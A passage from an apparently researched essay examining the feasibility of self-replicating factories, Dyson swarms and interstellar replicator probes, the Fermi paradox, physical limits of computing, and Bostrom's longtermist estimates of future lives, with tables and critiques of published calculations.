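Even a swarm with working controls has to remove failed collectors. If 1 percent of collectors failed each year and each took a year to remove, about 1 percent of the swarm would be out of control at any time. If those collectors had strayed into random orbits, each working collector would have to dodge one about every 16 years, so a swarm of billions would need a great many course corrections every day. More precise manufacturing could reduce the failure rate, but planets would still disturb the orbits of perfectly made collectors.

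### Crews and the first factories

Mikhail Shubov, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, plans a Dyson swarm that starts with only partial automation. He proposes a "guided" self-replicating factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, which people would direct on site or by remote control from Earth. The factory would have a power station, a plant that extracts materials, a plant that shapes and assembles them, and a transport system. Earth would supply the most complicated parts.

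Shubov measures each machine by how long it takes to make its own weight in products. A machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. A typical part passes through about five machines and assembly robots, so he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain. This suggests that shaping metal wouldn't prevent the factory from doubling within a year. The estimate is less informative about motors, bearings and computers. Shubov also thinks that designing the shaping and assembly system alone could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

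| Stage | Further doublings | Structures and machinery | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supporting colony | 10 to 12 | Several million tons | 20 to 50 gigawatts |
| Civilisation of a billion people in space | 15 to 18 | A trillion tons | 5 to 10 million gigawatts |
| Dyson swarm of habitats | 30 to 33 | 10¹⁹ tons | 3 × 10²⁴ watts |

The final swarm would house 10¹⁶ people but capture less than 1 percent of the Sun's output. Shubov gives a total of about 50 doublings, though his stages add up to somewhat more. At one doubling a year, the factory would need little more than half a century.

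But people can't multiply that fast. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to grow a little less than twofold with each doubling of the factory. The world's population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year. At 2.2 percent, growing from 8 billion people to 10¹⁶ would take about 640 years. A factory that needs crews in proportion to its size could grow no faster than its workforce, no matter how fast it could shape metal. Shubov considers a fully robotic factory beyond present technology and suggests that perhaps only a civilisation that already had a Dyson swarm could build such a factory. Armstrong and Sandberg assume instead that automation comes first and makes the swarm possible.

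Companies have begun to plan much smaller fleets of solar-powered machines in space. In June 2026 Elon Musk showed the design of a satellite that would run AI computers in Earth orbit. *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* (Grush and Arroyo, 2026) reports that each satellite would have solar panels spanning 230 feet and supply its computers with an average of 120 to 150 kilowatts. SpaceX plans about a million of these satellites and a Texas factory of more than 11 million square feet to make their solar panels.

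All one million together would supply up to 150 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the power the world uses. Capturing the Sun's whole output would take another 51 doublings. But the project is relevant to the early doublings, because it would test whether ordinary factories can mass-produce large solar collectors that survive in space and get rid of their own heat.

Musk has also proposed moving some of the manufacturing off Earth. In August 2026 he told investors that SpaceX planned to build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Loupia (2026), in *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*, reports that SpaceX's Starship rocket would carry robots there to assemble the satellites, which would then launch from the lunar surface. By November SpaceX was competing for NASA's $10 billion in contracts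 for a lunar base (Osmonbekov 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*).

A factory like this would save the energy of lifting finished satellites from Earth, but it would not be a replicator. As long as the robots came from Earth, lunar production could grow only as fast as rockets delivered them.

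## Sending replicators to other stars and galaxies

In many forecasts, a finished swarm then powers the launch of probes to other stars and galaxies. Sending fleets of settlers would take far too much energy, so the usual plan is to send a replicator that lands, copies itself from local rock and builds everything else on the spot. The launch system has to accelerate the replicator, along with the fuel it needs to stop, to nearly the speed of light, so the energy required depends heavily on the replicator's mass.

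The title of *Eternity in six hours* refers to the time a complete swarm would need to power launches toward every galaxy a fusion-powered probe could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that figure for a 30-gram replicator. Their broader claim, that spreading across the universe requires few resources on cosmic timescales, also holds for replicators that weigh hundreds of tons and take centuries to copy themselves.

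### Thirty grams or five hundred tons

Armstrong and Sandberg consider replicators from a molecular assembler of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms up to a limit of 500 tons, about 10²³ times as heavy. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) works out the design behind the upper bound. Freitas and Merkle describe it as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe, and note that it ignored nanotechnology. The ship weighs 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and flies at 12 percent of the speed of light. It lands about 500 tons of equipment, including a 443-ton "seed", on a small moon of a giant planet. Robots mine and refine the moon's rock, while balloon factories collect fuel from the planet's atmosphere.

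The seed takes 500 years to grow into a 346,000-ton factory, which takes another 500 years to build a new ship. The first copy therefore takes 1,000 years, although Armstrong and Sandberg give the copying time as 500. The seed grows by 1.3 percent a year, which is slower than today's world economy. Without first growing into a factory, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a ship.

Making chips was the hardest problem in Freitas's design. He calculated that the robots for making electronics would outweigh the rest of the seed if they had to start work immediately, so he has general-purpose robots multiply for 267 years before some of them turn into chip-makers. This assumes that both kinds of robot consist of mostly the same parts, which seems optimistic.

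The design needs complete closure, meaning it must be able to make all of its own parts, because nobody can send spares to another star. It doesn't need atomic precision. Its doubling time is about 52 years.

### The cost of stopping

A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, can accelerate a probe without using any of the probe's fuel. At the other end there is no launcher, so the probe has to carry its own brakes. If it uses a rocket, the ratio of its launch mass *M* to the mass *m* of the replicator is

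*M* / *m* = e^(artanh(*v*) / *w*)

where *v* is the probe's speed and *w* the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. (At low speeds artanh(*v*) is almost the same as *v*, but it grows without limit as *v* approaches 1.)

Because the ratio is exponential, the type of fuel matters a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate exhaust speeds of about 4 percent of light speed for nuclear fission, 8 percent for fusion and 57 percent for antimatter, which turns into energy when it meets ordinary matter. A fusion rocket that has to slow from 80 percent of light speed to a stop weighs about 450,000 times as much as its payload, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of nearly 14 tons, which they round up to 15.

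The next table gives their three cases. It assumes that the swarm captures all the Sun's light, a third of this energy reaches the launchers, and the launchers waste half of what they receive. The rows for 1 gram, 1 kilogram and 1 ton are their results scaled in proportion to mass.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kilograms |
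| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all launches: 1 gram | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 grams | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 16 hours | 8 days | 3 days |
| 1 ton | 2 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| 500 tons | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

Doubling a replicator's mass doubles the energy needed to launch it, because it needs twice as much fuel to stop and the whole probe is then twice as heavy. The launch time also depends on the size of the swarm. A swarm that captured 1 percent of the Sun's light would need 25 days to power the launch of the 30-gram fusion probes and 1.1 million years for the 500-ton ones.

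The supply of uranium is also a limit. A fission probe with a 500-ton replicator would weigh nearly 600 million tons, almost all of it uranium, and the plan calls for 231 million of these probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium. The fleet would need some 40,000 times as much, so nobody could carry out their 938-year project with the uranium in Mercury, or even in all the rocky planets.

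### Slower probes can carry more

Someone who could build only heavy replicators would do better to use fusion brakes and fly more slowly. The table below applies the same equation to a 500-ton replicator. The first row uses Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmology to estimate the reach at a speed they didn't consider.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
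|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 tons | About 750,000 | 18 seconds |
| 50% | 340,000 tons | 116 million | 200 days |
| 80% | 250 million tons | 762 million | 11,400 years |

Launching a 500-ton replicator at 10 percent of light speed takes slightly less energy than launching a 30-gram one at 80 percent. The slower replicators could still reach 750,000 galaxies, about a thousandth as many as the faster ones.

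Flying slowly also makes the plan less sensitive to engine efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the two most vulnerable parts of their design. They assume a fission rocket gets 90 percent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, but put current reactor designs at just over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the fission probe for a 30-gram replicator would weigh about 3,500 tons instead of 31 before rounding. If fusion engines were half as efficient as assumed, the six hours would become 50 days, and the 11,400 years would become 2.3 million. At 10 percent of light speed, though, halving the efficiency adds only about 60 percent to the launch mass.

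A probe might also avoid needing most of this fuel by using a magnetic sail, which would slow it by dragging against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out such methods to keep their estimate conservative, so their fuel requirements could be far too high.

### Three galaxies a year

Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies are steadily passing beyond the reach of anything sent from here. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay puts about three of them permanently out of range, which is one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

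The 11,400 years that the heavy fusion probes take to launch would therefore put at most about 34,000 galaxies out of reach, or two in every million. If waste heat stretched the dismantling of Mercury to 120,000 years, the loss would be 0.0024 percent. Ord finds that a delay of ten million years loses only about 0.2 percent, and that the proportions are much the same for any speed above 2 percent of light speed. A billion-year delay would lose about a fifth.

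Speed matters far more than an early launch. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so probes that flew 1 percent faster would reach about 3 percent more galaxies. That gain would justify a delay of about 150 million years. A civilisation in no danger of being overtaken by rivals would therefore have good reason to spend a very long time improving its engines.

All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If the expansion stops accelerating, Ord's limits may not apply, and the loss from delay would be even smaller.

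### Working after the flight

Building a probe that survives the journey could be harder than gathering the resources to launch it. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets, and half of the galaxies within reach of the fusion probes are more than 6 billion light years away. A coasting probe would take about 14 billion years to reach one of these, longer than the current age of the universe.

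The fuel would change over such periods. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the energy of fusion from deuterium and tritium, but tritium has a half-life of 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, but needs a much hotter reactor. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a fission probe would lose nearly all of it on the longest flights. The probe would have to carry a longer-lived isotope and convert it into fissile fuel on arrival. An antimatter probe would need a trap that never failed, and physicists at CERN have so far kept small numbers of antiprotons for little more than a year.

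Dust is the other assumption that Armstrong and Sandberg consider most vulnerable. They suppose that a probe has no shield but can repair the damage from a hit as powerful as a grenade blast. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then about

*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous particles. For flights at 99 percent of light speed they get 31 and round it up to 40. At the lower speeds, fewer grains are dangerous and two probes are enough.

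But they set *A* at one square centimetre for every probe, including the 15-ton one. Even with fuel as dense as water, a 15-ton probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long. They say it would fold up for the journey and unfold to brake. If its cross-section were ten centimetres square, the formula would require tens of trillions of launches for each of the farthest galaxies. For 500-ton replicators they "arbitrarily" keep two probes per galaxy, on the grounds that a big craft could carry shielding. That is reasonable, but nobody has designed such a shield.

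Gas would also damage the probe. At 80 percent of light speed, hydrogen atoms strike it like a beam from a particle accelerator. At the average density of ordinary matter in the universe, about one atom in every four cubic metres, an unprotected payload would receive roughly 100 grays of radiation a year. About 5 grays is enough to kill a person. A few metres of fuel in front of the payload would stop most of this radiation, which favours a long, thin probe.

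Shorter flights would ease all these problems. Ord suggests that craft could break the journey into many trips and accelerate again at the start of each, so they would need to survive for millions of years at a time instead of billions. On a trip of 10 million light years, a probe ten centimetres square would have about a 96 percent chance of avoiding a fatal collision with dust. If the probe then stopped for a thousand years to copy itself, that would add less than a hundredth of a percent to the travel time. Each stop also needs much less than a full Dyson swarm, since launching one 15-ton fusion probe takes about as much energy as the world now uses in three years.

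Travelling billions of light years in hops would require hundreds of rounds of copying, and errors could build up with each one. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights need only two or three generations of replicators to reach every star.

### An acorn on an asteroid

After landing, a 30-gram replicator would have to find its own energy, break down rock and eventually build another swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that organisms already solve many of these problems. For example, the replicator could crawl like a centipede to place its first solar collectors. It could also use lasers, mass spectrometry and a detailed knowledge of chemistry.

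The comparison between a replicator and an acorn is weaker than it looks. An oak gets nearly all its dry mass from air and water, and it grows at mild temperatures in soil that other organisms have already altered. A replicator on an asteroid would have to work with rock in a vacuum. It would also have to make solar collectors, computers and a gun that launches projectiles at more than half the speed of light, while an oak, like other organisms, makes only a narrow range of things.

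So a 30-gram probe must combine extremely small machinery, a very wide range of products and complete closure. This is much closer to near-perfect manufacturing than anything the swarm needs. The probe's senders could radio it better designs later, but they couldn't send it a missing part.

A heavier replicator has room for ordinary tools and needs fewer doublings to reach a given mass. A 30-gram replicator would have to double its mass 24 times to reach 500 tons, which would take 24 years at one doubling a year but more than 1,200 years at the pace of Freitas's seed. Both delays are negligible compared with the duration of a flight between galaxies.

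Builders could also make up for unreliable landings by sending more probes. If one landing in a thousand succeeds, sending 2,300 replicators to a galaxy would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With one-ton replicators and fusion brakes, powering all those launches would take about 26,000 years, and the delay would mean losing around five galaxies in every million. But extra probes won't help if asteroids in general lack something the design needs.

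### Why nobody has arrived

The same calculations apply to anyone else who might have tried this. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in our galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. According to Gizmodo, he estimated that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if they stopped to found colonies on the way. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler revised the argument, replacing the colonists with self-copying probes. The senders would have to pay for only the first few probes, and according to Centauri Dreams (2026), Tipler estimated that filling the galaxy would take 300 million years.

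Tipler's figure already leaves room for very slow machines. If probes travel a distance *D* in hops of length *h*, at speed *v*, and spend a time *c* on copying at each stop, the journey takes

(*D* / *h*) × (*h* / *v* + *c*)

Hart's crossing is about 65,000 light years. At the speed of Freitas's ship, each 10-light-year hop takes 83 years, and copying takes up almost all of the remaining time.

| Copying time at each stop | Time to cross the galaxy |
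|---|---|
| None | 540,000 years |
| 1,000 years (Freitas's design) | 7 million years |
| 100,000 years | 650 million years |
| 390,000 years (Freitas's seed without a factory) | 2.5 billion years |

The galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so even the last row leaves enough time. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could have reached every star within 2 billion years.

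Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reviews the objections Carl Sagan and William Newman made to Tipler in 1983. They suggested that visitors might have left the solar system alone because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations built machines to hunt down other civilisations' probes. Kipping cites later work by Duncan Forgan, who found that such hunters would not generally reduce the number of probes by much. Sagan and Newman also expected settlement to spread unevenly, by something like diffusion, and others have since shown that this can leave large regions empty.

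Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues developed the last idea in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). In their model, probes have a limited speed and range, stars drift past one another, and settlements eventually die out. New settlements come to balance lost ones across the galaxy. In some versions of the model, civilisations occupy much of the galaxy, but Earth's lack of visitors is still unsurprising. The result seems more convincing for living settlers, who may find few suitable worlds, than for machines that can use almost any asteroid, as Kipping points out.

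Unreliability weakens the Fermi argument more than mass or slowness does, because a line of probes dies out if each probe leaves fewer than one working copy on average. At 0.9 copies per probe, a line started by one probe will reach about ten systems on average. Even when the number of copies averages slightly above one, many lines die out early and leave gaps. Freitas thought his factory might last 5,000 years with good error correction, long enough to launch nine ships. Its descendants could then spread if more than one ship in nine succeeded.

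The possibility of probes from other galaxies makes the silence more puzzling. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if launched 2 billion years ago, and from 77 million if launched 5 billion years ago. Speed matters at this scale, since at a tenth of the speed of light the 2-billion-year figure drops to about 20,000 galaxies.

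Kipping models the spread of self-spreading machines across the whole universe using three inputs: how often a galaxy produces them, how fast they travel, and when they could first have appeared. At a tenth of light speed, they would occupy half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had produced them. Near light speed, one in a billion would have been enough. The required share of galaxies grows with the cube of the slowdown, so machines traveling ten times slower, at 1 percent of light speed, would need a share a thousand times larger, or one in a thousand. Copying times of thousands of years make no noticeable difference.

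Imperfect manufacturing could explain why no alien probes have reached us only if every civilisation found it impossible, even with millions of years to try, to build a complete replicator of any practical size that still works after its flight. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility of such a limit but see no theoretical reason for one. The absence of probes is only weak evidence for it, because intelligence may be so rare that nobody has sent any. Centauri Dreams quotes the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, Sagan's co-author, who thought that "we cannot reliably estimate" how likely intelligence is to emerge.

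## How much computing and how many lives the future could hold

Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and they often argue for preventing human extinction by estimating how many people could one day live. The largest of these estimates assumes computers built with molecular nanotechnology. Assuming ordinary computers instead makes the estimate several thousand times smaller, but this barely weakens the argument for preventing extinction, because the argument holds even if nobody ever leaves Earth.

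### From 10¹⁶ to 10⁵⁴

Bostrom gives three estimates in his 2013 paper. For the lowest, he assumes that Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.

The second estimate adds other planets. Bostrom's figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars like the Sun within reach. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, which gives at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10³² lives.

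For the highest estimate he replaces bodies with emulations, which are minds that run as software copied from human brains. The total in life-years is

*N* × (*C* / *b*) × *t*

where *N* is the number of stars, *C* the computing power available at each, *b* the computing power one mind needs, and *t* how long a star shines. Bostrom takes *C* as 10⁴² operations per second, *b* as 10¹⁷ and *t* as 5 billion years. Each star then runs 10²⁵ minds at once, and the total is a little over 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. (The paper also gives the total as 10⁷¹ operations. That must be a slip, since 10⁵⁴ years at 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸.)

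These inputs are rough. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom assumed that an average star could sustain 10 billion biological people. His 2013 assumptions imply a million per star, ten thousand times fewer. What matters to him is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge".

### The nanocomputer in the estimate

The 10⁴² figure comes from *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom describes it as the computing power of a star with a planet-sized computer built "using advanced molecular nanotechnology". He cites *Nanosystems* for the technology and an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury for the number. So the highest of the three estimates assumes something close to near-perfect manufacturing, while the lowest assumes no new technology.

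Bradbury called his design a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. Several shells of computers surround a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) expected nested shells to use 80 to 90 percent of a star's energy, compared with about 30 percent for a single shell.

Nesting Dyson spheres is probably unnecessary. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds little or no advantage in it for computing, and concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Today's chips couldn't take full advantage of the heat-tolerant design because they need to stay below about 100 °C.

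### The same star with present chips

The DGX B300 is a server for AI work that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells today. NVIDIA's specifications list a peak of 72 petaflop/s, or 7.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, at a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts. That peak includes a speedup from skipping some multiplications by zero. Without the speedup, the server does about half as many operations per second, which works out to 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule.

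If collectors turned a third of the Sun's output into electricity, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, servers like this could perform about 3 × 10³⁸ operations per second. That is about 1/3,000 of 10⁴², but still enough to run 3 × 10²¹ minds at Bostrom's rate, about 400 billion times the number of people alive today.

The comparison is inexact because the server's figure is for numbers stored in 8 binary digits, or bits, which is enough for much AI work but too coarse for most science. Bostrom doesn't define his "operations", and a 64-bit multiplication takes far more circuitry than an 8-bit one. For a newer server, NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists 400 petaflop/s at 4 bits and 140 at 8 bits, with a power draw of about 24 kilowatts. *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8*, a page from the British reseller Scan, lists only 0.264 petaflop/s at 64 bits for the same machine.

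| Hardware | Bits per number | Operations per second from a third of sunlight | Compared with 10⁴² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | 64 | 1.4 × 10³⁶ | 700,000 times fewer |
| DGX B300 | 8 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3,000 times fewer |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 7 × 10³⁸ | 1,400 times fewer |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | 4 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 500 times fewer |

The choice of number format therefore changes the result by a factor of about 1,500, as much as most people would expect from a new kind of computer. Nobody knows which format an emulated brain would need.

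Nobody knows how many operations per second an emulation of a human mind would need. Bostrom gives a typical estimate of 10¹⁷ "or less". In the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, which is about 10¹⁵ per second if spread over thirty years. If an emulation could run at that rate, present chips would support only about 30 times fewer minds than Bostrom's nanocomputers would at 10¹⁷.

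### Four Mercuries of servers

Materials would run out before energy. According to NVIDIA, a DGX B300 server weighs 168 kilograms, or 123 in a version that leaves its power supplies in the rack. Using a third of the Sun's output would take 8.7 × 10²¹ servers. Together, the heavier servers would weigh 1.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about four and a half times the mass of Mercury (3.3 × 10²³ kilograms). The lighter ones would weigh more than three times as much as Mercury.

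If builders turned all of Mercury into DGX B300 servers and got the collectors from somewhere else, the servers could use only about 7 percent of the Sun's output. They would perform 7 × 10³⁷ operations per second, 14,000 times fewer than 10⁴². Even this estimate is generous, because much of Mercury is the wrong material and the servers are air-cooled, so they would also need radiators in space.

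Material is therefore the tighter limit for servers as they are now built, by a factor of three to five, but lighter servers could change that. The processor chips in a server weigh only some tens of grams, and most of the rest is casing, circuit boards, heat sinks, fans and power supplies. If servers weighed 19 kilograms each for the same power, half of Mercury's mass would be enough to build them. Making them that light looks like an ordinary engineering problem, and builders who couldn't solve it could also take apart Venus, which has about fifteen times Mercury's mass.

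Keeping the servers running for 5 billion years is harder, because recycling losses would add up as they would for the swarm's collectors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the useful life of an AI chip at about five years, partly because better chips replace it. If recycling lost 1 percent of the material every five years, the system would deliver only as much computing in total as it would in 500 years at full capacity, a ten-millionth of what Bostrom's calculation assumes. The lost atoms would still be in orbit, and a civilisation with that much energy could presumably refine the scrap again. But the total would still depend far more on thorough recycling than on faster chips.

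### How far chips can improve

Ho and colleagues also estimate how efficient ordinary chips could ever become. They consider CMOS, the technology in nearly all present processors, and exclude both engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes and any fundamentally different way of computing. Nearly all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so the energy per operation is

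*E* = *QN* + *cLNV*²

where *Q* is the energy lost when one transistor switches, *N* the number of switches (and of wires charged) per operation, *c* the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* the length of each wire and *V* the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that might be achievable, drew values at random many times, and found a central limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times better than NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, after adjusting for the number format. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction.

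At that limit, a third of the Sun's output would power 6 × 10⁴¹ operations per second, more than half of the supposed nanotechnology figure. At 16 bits, it would power about 4 × 10⁴⁰, because the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The best case assumes transistor gates as narrow as half a nanometre, the width of one repeating unit of silicon crystal. Making those reliably would probably require control over individual atoms. The pessimistic end of the range is close to what the industry plans for the 2030s.

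Landauer's principle sets a much higher limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is again Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule and leaves room for improvement of about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over today's chips. With a third of sunlight, such computers would beat Bostrom's 10⁴² about 4,000 times over. Real devices would fall short, because Ho and colleagues expect that storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the minimum energy.

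Davidson and colleagues combine this with their estimates for software and energy. They measure everything in "effective compute", the amount of computing an AI system would need to have the same abilities with present software.

| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ | No new manufacturing |
| Chips of the present kind | About 200 | Better versions of present factories |
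| Chips near Landauer's limit | Another 10⁴ | New devices, perhaps atomically precise |
| More chips and energy on Earth | 3 × 10⁵ | Automated industry |
| Collecting all sunlight in space | 10⁹ | A Dyson swarm |

Together these come to about 33 orders of magnitude, and only about four of them plausibly depend on placing atoms precisely. The software gains wouldn't directly make room for more emulated people, but even without them most of the improvement comes from capturing more energy. The estimate for Earth looks somewhat high because it assumes that solar power could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the world uses now, while Binder's film would supply about 333 times as much if it covered all land. Correcting for that removes one order of magnitude.

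Cheap manufacturing alone would also lower the price of computing only so far, because chips need electricity to run. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chips were free, the computing would cost about one-eleventh as much. Any further reduction would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

All of these limits assume that computing happens at around room temperature. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so a joule will power more computation later, as the universe cools. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a civilisation that waited about 1.4 trillion years could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. It could also use reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, though Sandberg and colleagues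 note that correcting errors and creating fresh memory would still take energy. All these figures are upper bounds rather than designs for computers, and *Ultimate physical limits to computation* says there is "no guarantee" that anyone will ever reach its own, still higher limits.

### What the case against extinction needs

Bostrom argues that preventing extinction is worth more than almost anything else people could do. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. If an action lowers the chance of extinction by Δ*p*, and the future would otherwise hold *L* lives, the action is worth

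Δ*p* × *L*

lives. At the lowest level, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom draws this conclusion himself, from the estimate that leaves out space travel and software minds. So on his premises the argument needs no progress in manufacturing whatever.

He then makes a more extreme comparison, which does depend on the larger numbers. Even if the highest estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures actually give 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times the number he states. The next table leaves out the 1 percent factor and shows both comparisons at each level.

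| Future | Lives | Value of cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ | Value of cutting risk by 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives | A ten-thousandth of a life |
| Biological people on other planets | 10³² | 10²⁴ | 10¹² |
| Emulations on DGX B300s, one Mercury per star | 7 × 10⁴⁷ | 7 × 10³⁹ | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| Emulations on DGX B300s, a third of starlight | 3 × 10⁴⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Emulations on nanocomputers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ | 10³² |

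The second comparison fails completely if people stay on Earth. Its value changes by 36 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows, and the quality of the computers accounts for only about four of them. The largest changes come from settling space and replacing bodies with software. Replacing bodies with software is as much a philosophical question as a technical one, because emulations count towards the total only if they have experiences that matter.

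Slow spacecraft would reduce the computing and the number of lives possible in the future by about as much as poor computers would. By the estimates in the previous section, probes that fly at 10 percent of light speed reach roughly 5,500 times fewer galaxies than probes that fly at 99 percent.

A more damaging assumption is that if humanity avoids extinction this century, it will survive long enough to produce the 10¹⁶ lives that the future could hold. Bostrom reports that typical estimates of existential risk for this century are 10 to 20 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in every century, humanity would last ten more centuries on average, and a population of a billion would produce about 10¹⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁶. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth a hundred lives, which is still good but no longer overwhelming. Bostrom would presumably answer that a civilisation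 can become safe, for example by spreading to other stars or by reaching technological maturity, the point where its control over nature nears the feasible maximum. That is a reasonable hope, but the Earth-only argument then depends on risk falling to a very low level and staying there.

### Safety, speed and people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculates that every century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. He still concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

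The number of lives cancels out of that comparison between delay and extinction. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of it, whether it holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Worse computers reduce the losses from delay and extinction by the same proportion. So if slow factories needed 2,100 years to complete a Dyson swarm, avoiding that delay would be worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by 0.0002 percentage points.

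The speed of manufacturing matters far more on a person-affecting view, which holds that people have obligations mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it shortens actual lives, and the loss of potential lives doesn't count. Bostrom accepts that preventing extinction would then be very important but wouldn't override everything else. He adds that someone who holds this view has a reason to want rapid progress, since people alive now could benefit from an enormous future only if something, perhaps nanotechnology that halts ageing, kept them alive to see it. A two-century delay, which is trivial if potential lives count, would mean that everyone alive now died before they could benefit.

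### Tiny chances of enormous futures

The most extreme hypothesis that a person can't rule out determines the expected total. For the bottom two emulation rows, a 1 percent chance of the 10⁵² lives possible with nanocomputers contributes 10⁵⁰, about 30 times what present chips contribute at full confidence. Anyone who gives even a one-in-a-million chance to multiplying computation by 10³⁰ through waiting has to raise the expected total by a factor of 10²⁴.

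Critics object that expected-value calculations like this shouldn't guide choices. Suppose a project has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving a future of 10⁵² lives. Its expected value is 10²² lives, so anyone who maximises expected value must prefer it to saving all 8 billion people alive today for certain. Most people find that absurd. Bostrom concedes in a note that "extremely small chances" raise important unresolved issues for theories that add up value, but he sets them aside.

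One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this has its own problems. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive changes the chance of dying by less than one in a million, so people who ignored every chance that small would never wear one. Any threshold also treats two almost identical risks completely differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

The smallest figures are also hard to use in practice, because nobody can know that a project lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ and doesn't raise it by the same amount. Bostrom warns that when an analysis finds a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake may be much larger. The same applies to a tiny reduction in risk. He also says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly have an effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", large enough to outweigh the direct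 benefit. If nearly every large action has effects of that size in an unknown direction, the enormous totals of future lives give little help in choosing between actions.

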